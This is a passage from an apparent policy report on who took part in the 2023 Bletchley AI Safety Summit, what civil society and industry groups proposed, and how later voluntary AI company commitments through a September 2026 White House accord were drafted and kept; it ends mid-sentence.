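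In UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), Clifford said that only companies "building the most powerful models" would come, so that they would face proper scrutiny. The final list was broader. It included Palantir, a data analysis company, Darktrace, a cyber security company, and the Omidyar Group, an investment organisation. Of the 40 industry bodies, 34 were technology companies and 20 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Even so, Ekaterina Almasque, a venture capitalist at OpenOcean, told The Next Web (2023) that the summit had shut out many AI start-ups.

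Politicians complained too. Labour's Alex Davies-Jones told PoliticsHome that the government had not briefed the opposition at all. In the Commons debate of 9 November, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a Scottish National Party MP accused ministers of actively excluding the devolved governments. Donelan answered that AI was not a devolved matter and that she had met her Scottish and Welsh counterparts days earlier. When a Labour MP asked why the creative industries had not been included, she replied that a two-day meeting on frontier AI could not include everybody, and that ministers had held separate roundtables for those industries.

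It is hard to reconstruct how officials chose whom to invite. An MP asked for the invitation list later in November 2023, but the UK government only pointed him to the published list of organisations, which doesn't show who declined or who asked for a place and did not get one. In January 2024 the government was still promising a more detailed list of attendees.

### What the workshops contributed

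The government arranged events before the summit for people who could not attend. Its four official partners were the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society. Tech Monitor presented the partnerships as a response to worries that large technology companies would shape the agenda, though techUK is the technology industry's trade association. The programme grew to 24 events, including roundtables for venture capital firms, think tanks and chief executives, and drew hundreds of people. Some sessions, such as the British Academy roundtable on AI for the public good, were private. Members of the public could question Clifford on X and Donelan on LinkedIn.

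On 31 October, the UK government published a summary of participants' views. Participants broadly agreed that the risks chosen for the summit were real, but they added deepfakes, online fraud, biased systems, autonomous weapons and lost jobs. Some warned that complicated rules could favour technology giants over start-ups and lead to regulatory capture. Participants also often raised the lack of a clear, shared body of evidence about the risks.

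The summary is weak evidence of what outsiders thought. It could include a point that only one participant had made, nobody had to support their claims, and the text names no speakers. It is even weaker evidence that outsiders influenced the summit. The government said the views had "helped shape the conversation", and noted that its new AI safety institute would examine bias and disinformation as well as extreme risks. But it did not identify any change to the summit that came from a workshop, so the exercise fell short of what IAP2 expects of a consultation.

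### Inside the meeting

The first day was mostly eight roundtables, and their agenda was broader than the introduction paper suggested. The chairs' summaries, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), contain some surprisingly strong statements.

| Subject | Chair | A point from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | The best models already make attacks slightly easier for unskilled people |
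| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw an openly released model |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | It may be suitable to restrict or even pause some development |
| Effects on society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Governments should include a wide range of citizens, for example on advisory boards |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, UK minister | Company policies do not replace regulation |
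| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Existing harms matter as well as emerging ones |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Cooperation should narrow global inequalities |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, UK chief scientific adviser | Vendors should carry the burden of proof on safety |

Four of the chairs came from governments and four from universities, research institutes or non-profits; none was a company executive. Schaake's group applied the language of catastrophe to known frontier AI, describing its effects as an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality. McLean's group said that it needed to hear from the public. Several of the critics' arguments therefore entered the record, although most of the critics were not there.

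The summaries, however, do not attribute remarks to speakers or show how many people agreed, and the UK published them as chair of the meeting, without adopting them as policy. In its overall statement as chair, the UK government reported that participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". These were close to the risks it had listed at the start.

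The summit split into two sessions on the second day. Sunak met a group of like-minded countries to discuss security and the testing of models before release, while Donelan chaired a discussion for ministers from all the countries, including China. Clifford described Donelan's session as "country-only". The government had announced that Sunak's session would bring together a small group of governments, companies and experts, and Byline Times found no sign that civil society had a place in it. Leading developers were parties to the testing arrangement, which Clifford called a landmark, but most of the non-profits that had spoken the day before therefore probably had no say in it.

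### The open letter of 30 October

Two days before the summit opened, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents 48 British unions, published an open letter to Sunak with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. It made two complaints. The government had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI, and it had concentrated on speculative dangers from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. The full text, which the TUC published, lists harms that people were already experiencing:

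- dismissal by an algorithm;
- unfair profiling of people who apply for loans;
- biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing;
- pressure on artists and small businesses as a few companies gain power.

The letter called for affected communities to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at Bletchley and in the work that followed, but proposed no particular law. In *AI blog series*, a set of interviews from the Royal Academy of Engineering, Towers argued for including workers because they know their own jobs best, and because they find it hard to challenge AI at work when employers often do not explain how they use it.

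The organisers described the signatories as more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners, so the often-repeated figure of 100 organisations is probably too high. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also named Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the AI Council, and the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, both former government advisers. One of the union federations behind the letter, the International Trade Union Confederation, had 191 million members. The federations' membership totals overlap because national federations belong to the international ones, and the members had not voted on the text.

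The government had in effect answered four days earlier. Frances O'Grady, a Labour peer and former head of the TUC, had asked whether the summit would cover hiring, firing and surveillance at work, and whether the TUC would be invited. Camrose replied that the summit was not about the labour market or workers' rights (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2023). He thanked unions for their engagement so far and said he looked forward to more of it after the summit, but did not address the invitation. On 13 November, O'Grady (2023) told the Lords that the government had rolled out the red carpet for technology moguls and for the governments of China and Saudi Arabia, and said those governments at least brought expertise on mass surveillance.

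### The AI Fringe and the People's Panel

Other people held their own meetings in London that week. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* reports that the letter's three coordinators spoke at the AI and Society Forum on 31 October. The AI Fringe, a larger series of public talks, brought together companies, academics and campaigners. At one session Gina Neff, who directs a Cambridge research centre on technology and democracy, said that Bletchley had given too little room to civil society and the concerns of the Global South. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Developing and Deploying AI* records that she shared the stage with Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson in the Lords. The Fringe reached at least one legislator, but he belonged to an opposition party and had no control over the summit.

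Connected by Data also ran the People's Panel on AI, a small group of ordinary citizens who followed the Fringe and then made recommendations. The panel was that week's closest equivalent to the public involvement that Schaake's roundtable called for, but it met too late to affect the summit's scope or guest list.

### Whether the summit had to be so small and so narrow

The government had good reasons for a narrow scope. Clifford said that in the summer the organisers would probably have been satisfied just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. They had about five months to prepare and wanted the United States and China to sign the same text. Including predictive policing and workers' rights would have made agreement harder and might have left the summit with nothing. The letter also overstated how remote the chosen risks were. Loss of control may have been remote, but misuse for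 cyber attacks was a near-term worry, and participants in Champagne's roundtable thought existing models already made such misuse slightly easier.

The choice of guests is harder to defend. Lack of space can't explain the TUC's absence, because the list had 120 names and included companies that did not build frontier models. Camrose attributed it to the summit's scope, but the summit then held a session on elections, crime and inequality, and Clifford told MPs a week later that bias in an AI system was a safety risk. If those subjects were within scope, some of the people who deal with them every day should have been invited. The Institute for the Future of Work's *AI as Co-Pilot* (2023) pointed out that work was not on the formal agenda, yet Sunak commented on it in his closing remarks.

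Leaving other harms to other processes also works only if those processes lead to action. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons technology committee, reminded Donelan that the white paper had envisaged a law requiring regulators to have due regard to its AI principles. He pointed out that the bill was missing from the King's Speech, which set out the government's programme for the coming year. Donelan said that the government would legislate eventually but saw no need to rush.

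Eighteen civil society bodies were on the list, including AI Now and Mozilla, which also signed the letter. Some critics therefore overstated the exclusion of civil society. In RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, the researcher Stephanie Hare called civil society "noticeably absent", and Open Rights Group said that the government had excluded critical expert and activist voices. ARTICLE 19's *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* more accurately referred to a few selected representatives. The selection favoured research organisations and left out groups that answer to a large membership, such as unions. Even the Royal Society and the British Academy, which had hosted workshops and attended the summit, joined two other academies in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *UK National Academies joint statement on the UK’s AI Safety Summit* to ask for action on immediate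 harms as well as existential risk.

### Participation at Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit of May 2024, co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, was smaller. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments, including the hosts, and three multilateral organisations, compared with 28 and seven at Bletchley. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Carnegie Endowment and the Future of Life Institute were among the civil society guests at both summits. Britain's preparations also involved familiar partners. Donelan spoke at a techUK event, followed by a panel from the British Academy, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK itself.

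France and India opened their summits to more organisations but also covered many more subjects, and frontier safety no longer dominated the agenda as it had at Bletchley. The Paris summit of February 2025 admitted far more people and made the future of work one of its main themes, which British unions had wanted in 2023. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 added a large public exhibition.

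## What outside groups proposed to the summit and what came of it

In the months before the Bletchley summit, outside groups published advice to the UK government on what the summit should achieve. Some industry leaders wanted a scientific panel. Safety non-profits wanted audits, licences and a global agency, and rights groups wanted laws against harms that were already happening. Governments took up several of the easier ideas and postponed or ignored most of the others. Even when governments did what a group had asked, the dates and a leaked draft often suggest that officials were already working on it.

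### What governments agreed

The first of the summit's four main outcomes was a joint statement on 1 November by 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also noted that AI was already in use in housing, employment and justice, and that fairness, bias and privacy needed attention. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop national policies, which could differ from country to country. The text contains no deadlines, budgets or legal duties.

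A smaller group agreed on safety testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries, the EU and ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. China was not among them. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models, before and after release, for threats to national security and harms to society. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Neither document explains what would happen if a model failed.

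The other two outcomes were Britain's new AI Safety Institute and a report on the state of the science. The institute's first milestone was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. All the countries present backed the report, and the UK's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair the group writing it. It became the *International AI Safety Report*.

### What outside groups asked for

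The most detailed plan came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, on 10 September. Its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) included a complete draft declaration, under which governments would meet every six months, require independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release, and set up a working group to design a global agency. FLI also wanted licences for large training runs, and wanted any company attending to submit its safety plans in advance. Although FLI is known for its warnings about future AI, it also proposed a session on harm from simple algorithms, with Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal as examples.

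FLI cited an August working paper in which Robert Trager and other academics drew on a study of comparable bodies to propose their own agency, an International AI Organisation.

In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) made 18 recommendations to the government and its Foundation Model Taskforce. The institute argued that Britain would achieve its ambitions for AI, which included hosting the summit, only if it regulated AI effectively at home.

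The best-known industry proposal came from Mustafa Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, who had run Google. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023), published in the *Financial Times* on 19 October, called for an International Panel on AI Safety. It would be modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. The new panel would assess what AI systems could do, what risks they posed and where they might be in three years. It would do no original research and propose no policy. Eight days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and four others joined Suleyman and Schmidt in publishing a fuller version. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) added that the panel should have stable, independent funding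 and avoid acquiring regulatory powers.

Some of the civil society guests published a joint statement on the summit's first day, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). Its signatories, seven organisations and five individuals, asked governments to enforce existing laws and pass new ones on independent testing, liability and redress, with real sanctions. They also wanted research meant to guide policy to be clearly independent of industry. The signatories included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which works on extreme risks, so support for binding rules extended beyond groups concerned with present harms. The communiqué was more specific about legislation than the unions' open letter.

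Four of the five individuals also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published around the same time, which argued that open and transparent approaches would be critical to safety. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral signed it too. Their companies publish model weights and had a commercial interest in being able to continue.

Others wanted development to stop. FLI's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on the largest experiments, and by FLI's count more than 30,000 people had signed it. In late October, Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further and called for a halt.

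| Proposal | Who asked, and when in 2023 | Closest outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies submit safety plans before the summit | FLI, September | Seven companies publish their policies | Adopted |
| Summits every six months | FLI, September | South Korea and France agree to host the next two | Partly adopted |
| Scientific panel on AI safety | Suleyman and Schmidt, October | A report on the state of the science, but no independent organisation | Partly adopted |
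| Mandatory independent testing | FLI, September; civil society guests, November | Governments and companies agree to test models voluntarily | Partly adopted |
| Global agency for AI | Trager and colleagues, August; FLI, September | None | Absent |
| Stronger domestic regulation | Ada Lovelace Institute, July; civil society guests, November | No AI bill in the UK's programme for the coming year | Absent |
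| Openness as a basis for safety | Mozilla and co-signatories, around the summit | The chair notes a debate about open models | Absent |
| Pause in frontier development | FLI, March; Soares, October | One roundtable raises the possibility | Absent |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. FLI wanted governments to prohibit the release of any model that failed its audit, so a reader who cares most about legal force could reasonably mark mandatory testing as absent. "Absent" also doesn't always mean that governments considered an idea and rejected it, since a two-day meeting of 28 countries cannot pass laws. But Britain also left an AI bill out of the King's Speech five days after the summit. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown note in *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do* that a parliamentary committee had pressed for one.

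### Why a match does not prove influence

Officials may have had an idea before a group proposed it, or heard it from several groups at once. A group may also learn what officials are planning and then recommend it in public. To trace a proposal, a researcher has to date it, find the earliest official version of the idea, and look for unusual details that appear in both. Participants' accounts help, though ministers and campaigners both tend to claim credit.

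The communiqué's signatories wrote that companies could not be allowed to "assign and mark their own homework". Sunak (2023) had used almost the same phrase six days earlier, on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, so he cannot have taken it from them, though he may have heard it from other campaigners. They also drew different conclusions from it. Sunak wanted government experts to test models with the companies' cooperation, while the signatories wanted laws that required testing, with regulators and researchers setting the terms of access.

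Another difficulty is that a group's influence is hard to trace when its recommendations are broad. A year after the summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024) described itself as a "key civil society participant" at Bletchley and summarised its recommendations as broad aims, starting with a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks were. The Declaration arguably went some way towards that aim, but many others shared it, including the hundreds of experts whose warning about extinction Sunak quoted in his October speech. A specific request, such as mandatory audits by independent third parties, is much easier to check.

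This method also misses proposals made in private. Some frontier companies had been in formal talks with Sunak's representatives since early September, and any suggestions they made there may not appear in any public record. Comparing published documents therefore probably understates industry's contribution.

### The scientific panel

Judging by the public timeline, Suleyman and Schmidt succeeded very quickly. They published their article on 19 October. A week later Sunak proposed a global expert panel, citing the IPCC as his inspiration, and a week after that every country at the summit agreed to support the panel's report.

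But the article was not the source of the official plan. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), published by Bloomberg the same day, described a draft of the summit's joint statement dated 16 October. In a document circulated with the draft, the UK had already proposed that academics from different countries compile an annual "state of the science" report summarising existing research. Governments would nominate the experts.

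Suleyman and Schmidt may still have suggested the idea privately, or officials may have mentioned it to them. Suleyman's company was one of the seven that sent the government their safety policies, so he had a way to raise it with officials. The idea was also older than the article. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, complained that the summit had "revived" it. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) credited only the climate panel.

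The longer version of the proposal came out the day after Sunak's announcement, so it could have influenced only the details. Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote it, chaired the summit's roundtable on international cooperation, which put a shared understanding of frontier AI first among its priorities. He had access, but the report was already British policy by then.

The official design also differed from the proposal. Suleyman and Schmidt had asked for a body led by scientists instead of diplomats or political appointees, and their co-authors wanted it to have its own funding. Scientists wrote the report, but a British ministry commissioned it and representatives of the participating countries advised them. This arrangement was quicker to set up and gave governments a reason to accept the findings, but it was somewhat less independent.

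The idea may also have come from the government's workshops. In its summary of them on 31 October, the UK government wrote that there would be "significant benefit" in a synthesised assessment of the world's evidence, and that Britain would be well placed to lead one. Sunak had announced the report five days earlier. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* dates its own official roundtable to 12 October, before the leaked draft, and says the official events were meant to feed directly into planning. They could therefore have had some influence, but the government's summary does not connect the idea to any particular event.

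### Meetings, company plans and testing

FLI has a better claim to have influenced the timing of the next summit. In September it had asked for meetings every six months and suggested May 2024 for the second. More than five weeks later, Milligan and Deutsch reported that the UK was aiming for six-monthly meetings, and the Seoul summit took place in May 2024. Both the interval and the month match, and the order of events supports influence more strongly here than for any of the other seven proposals. Still, six months is an obvious interval, and the government's objectives of early September had already included a "forward process" for cooperation. The Declaration's signatories promised only to meet again in 2024. Later summits were also further apart, with Paris nine months after Seoul and New Delhi a year after Paris.

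The case that FLI influenced the company plans is weaker. Donelan invited developers to put forward their policies within days of FLI's recommendation, but one of the summit's published objectives already concerned the measures that individual organisations should take. Officials could also build on the White House commitments of July. FLI wanted the plans shared with other governments, and Britain went further by publishing them online.

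Government testing of AI models has an even clearer official origin. FLI asked companies to share information with Britain's taskforce, and it endorsed an existing plan when it welcomed the government's "intention" to make the taskforce available to other countries. *On the UK Summit*, a review of the summit and of earlier proposals, lists similar advice in a July post by Navigating AI Risks, which urged the taskforce to develop risk assessment methods and examine the best current models. But the government had already put £100 million into the taskforce, which then became the AI Safety Institute, and Sunak said that leading companies had given Britain privileged access to their models. Outside advice may have affected what the institute studied, but it can hardly explain why Britain had a testing body to expand.

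### How the Declaration's wording changed

The leaked draft makes it possible to see what changed in the Declaration during the last two weeks of negotiation.

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of the harm | "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
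| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Developers with a special responsibility | Those with "potentially dangerous" capabilities | Those with "potentially harmful" systems |

Most of the changes make the text less alarming. The clearest example is the removal of the passage about AI systems that might seek influence and reduce human control. This was the danger that groups such as FLI most wanted governments to acknowledge. The word "catastrophic" remained. FLI's draft declaration had used it, but it was also common in warnings by scientists and developers.

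It is unclear who asked for the softer wording. Officials hoped to settle the text by 25 October, and techUK and the technology department had planned a roundtable for the 17th where the trade association's members could say what a good summit outcome would be. Industry therefore had a chance to ask for changes before the text was final. So did every government that had received the draft, and governments had far more leverage than a trade association because each had to accept the final wording. The European Commission, for instance, wanted the approach to fit its own AI legislation.

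The final text also expresses concern that frontier AI could amplify disinformation, and it includes the passage on housing, employment and justice. Rights groups had pressed for attention to such harms all autumn, but Bloomberg quoted only parts of the draft, so the draft may already have contained these passages. The communiqué cannot be the reason for them, because its signatories released it on the day governments announced the Declaration.

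### What the adopted proposals had in common

Governments took up ideas that required no new law, could begin almost at once, and left every participant free to withdraw. The technology department could commission a report, the taskforce could become an institute, and companies could publish policies that some of them had already written. A global agency would have needed years of negotiation, and a domestic law would have needed time in Parliament. The government received conflicting advice on open models. FLI wanted restrictions above certain levels of capability, while Mozilla's co-signatories saw openness as a protection. The Declaration does not address the subject, and in practice this favoured Mozilla's side because nobody faced a new restriction.

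Ministers were willing to spend money on something that gave Britain expertise and prestige, but much less willing to impose duties on companies. Suleyman and Schmidt promised that their panel would be "cheap to run", but the institute was not cheap. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Sunak committed to funding its work for the rest of the decade. Low cost is therefore only a limited explanation for which proposals the government took up.

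That preference came before most of the advice. Sunak said on 26 October that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Suleyman and Schmidt had argued similarly a week earlier that lawmakers needed a basic understanding of AI, which they lacked, before they could regulate it properly. They also described their panel as "above all achievable". People who know what a government is likely to accept can ask for that, so their success may owe more to predicting what ministers will agree to than to influencing them.

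The communiqué's signatories rejected the idea that understanding had to come before action. They cited a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy and security failures, and argued that gaps in some areas of research should not delay action in others. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, said in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* that a narrow focus on long-term safety might distract policymakers from harms already affecting people's rights.

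The two sides were partly talking about different systems. It made sense to study future models before writing detailed rules for them, but not to delay regulating software that decides who gets welfare benefits, because its failures were well documented. The government could have commissioned the report and introduced a bill on existing uses of AI in the same month, so its lack of knowledge about frontier models does not explain why it did only one.

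Access to the leaders' meetings did not change this. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute attended both days and, on the second, warned government leaders and company executives that a handful of companies were entrenching their dominance over the economy and social institutions (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). Neither the Declaration nor the testing statement deals with market power, and the testing statement gave the leading developers a formal partnership with governments. Her speech came too late to affect the Declaration, and probably too late to affect the testing statement.

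The call for a pause made the least progress. The Guardian's *Sunak announces UK AI safety institute but declines to support moratorium* (2023) reported Sunak's refusal a week before the summit. The roundtable on loss of control raised the idea, but the chair's list of eight more ambitious policies for future summits, published a day later, leaves it out. The list does include a presumption that models are dangerous until proven safe. Nappert-Rosales and Finlayson-Brown report that at his closing press conference Sunak rejected requiring companies to prove their systems safe and said that checking them was primarily the government's job. The first item on the list was a suggestion from several participants that the companies' voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law.

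## Voluntary commitments negotiated between governments and companies

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. These were the leading example of such commitments when, less than four months later, several participants at the Bletchley summit suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law. Governments have since announced other sets, including one at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and one at the White House on 29 September 2026. None of these three sets includes a penalty for companies that break their commitments, and civil society has no documented part in writing any of them.

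### How a commitment comes about

A government usually provides the occasion and the publicity, but either side can write the text. Each company then decides whether to sign, so a draft can't be much stronger than the most important companies will accept. After the announcement, each signatory interprets and carries out its own promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways voluntary commitments can fail. A company may refuse to take part, sign and do nothing, do only some of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders can't verify. Voluntary schemes often lack any monitoring, so the public may wrongly assume that a company has changed its behaviour because it signed.

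| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it | Unclear; the talks were private | Unclear; the UK and South Korea announced it | Reportedly Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, with help from Nvidia's chief executive and officials |
| Companies that signed | 7, later 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Main promises | Test new models, protect their weights, share and publish information on risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Set up internal controls and have insiders and outsiders audit them |
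| Who checks | No appointed body | Mainly the companies, through public reporting | An external auditor and a committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for breach | None | None | None |
| Civil society's part in drafting | None documented | None documented | None documented |

### The White House commitments of 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists all eight commitments. The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models, with particular attention to weapons, cyber attacks, self-replication and discrimination. They would share information about dangers with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated audio and images, public reports on major new models, and research on risks to society. Finally,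 they promised to develop frontier AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, though companies that sell AI gave up little by agreeing to this.

Where a promise concerned particular models, the July 2023 wording covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This excluded products that millions of people were using. Andrew Strait made the same complaint about the Frontier Model Forum's definition that year. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. A company behind the leaders might never have built a model that the July wording covered. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

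The commitments mention civil society once, saying that companies developing shared safety standards would engage with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate". This wording left the companies to decide when to do so. Advocates disagreed about how much credit the result deserved. In Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), the campaign group's leader, Nicole Gill, applauded the administration for bringing the largest companies together. In PBS's *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors" was not enough and called for a much wider public debate.

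### Whether companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's words. For instance, the promise to prioritise research on risks to society became four indicators, one of them about protecting children. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described, so leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

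The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher than those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that extra time explains the gap, because the later group also had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suspect the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, some high scores may reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

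| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Red teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Watermarks and similar labels | 92% |

The study's two figures for security differ because the researchers gave Palantir zero in their summary and 100% in their detailed table. Security is among the weakest areas either way. The figure for watermarks is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models earned the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

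Within information sharing, the most important result for governments is that only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. They earned it through agreements that let the US AI safety institute test their models directly. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium run by the institute, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to give officials anything they had not already made public.

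These scores are based on documents, like the Leverhulme Centre's scores for the UK replies. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish what they did, so a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the security of model weights, because a detailed account could help a thief. But at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each of the three security points, so the others could probably disclose more.

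Some scores may also be too generous. The White House had not defined what counted as protecting children or advancing privacy, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter when a company only claimed to have met a commitment. Meta considered its public releases enough to fulfil the promise on information sharing, but the researchers wanted evidence of more than public disclosure.

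They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has complied. They also recommend that governments tailor commitments to each company's role, because it makes little sense to ask a firm that develops few models for elaborate protection of model weights. Companies would report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing, and separate new measures from those they would have taken anyway.

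### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The Seoul commitments drew signatories from more countries. Nine of the 16 had already joined the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI (United States), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), and Zhipu.ai (China).

Under the text that the UK government published, each company would produce a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk became intolerable. A company that could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds would not develop or deploy the model. This is the strongest promise in any of the three texts, but each company sets its own thresholds.

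Several non-profits attended the Seoul summit, but that doesn't show that they saw or influenced the commitments. Under the commitments, civil society has only a possible role afterwards, in assessing risks. Companies agreed to explain how outsiders, including civil society and the public, take part in these assessments, if at all, so a company could keep this promise by saying that it consults nobody.

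Outsiders can check whether companies met the deadline, while most of the White House promises are too indefinite to check in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published a year after the deadline, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. One of them, Nvidia, was not among the original 16 signatories, so the comparison covers at most eleven of the 16. Some signatories had probably still not produced a comparable framework, although the comparison is not exhaustive and doesn't show who published on time.

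### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge

A company can also keep its framework but remove its most important promise. Anthropic rewrote its framework on 24 February 2026 and dropped its original pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

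The reported reason was competitive pressure, which Anthropic had warned Californian legislators about in its letter supporting SB 53. The new condition resembles the exception that ARC Evals suggested in 2023, though ARC Evals would have allowed it only as a last resort.

The revision is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul, because a model's risks don't shrink when a competitor catches up. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds and allows for changes. The signatories and governments created no body to settle such a dispute.

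Companies still stop work voluntarily, so the title of the February 2026 account of the change in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was premature. The day before the 2026 accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. On the day of the accord, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). However, companies that pause voluntarily can also decide when to resume.

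### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier sets of commitments, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

The idea came from a company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson and that they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives, whose support Huang helped win.

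Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that five people familiar with the meeting gave Politico a similar account. Two of them said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. All these sources were anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two news organisations reached similar conclusions. Neither account includes any role for civil society.

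The agreement fits on one page. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control:

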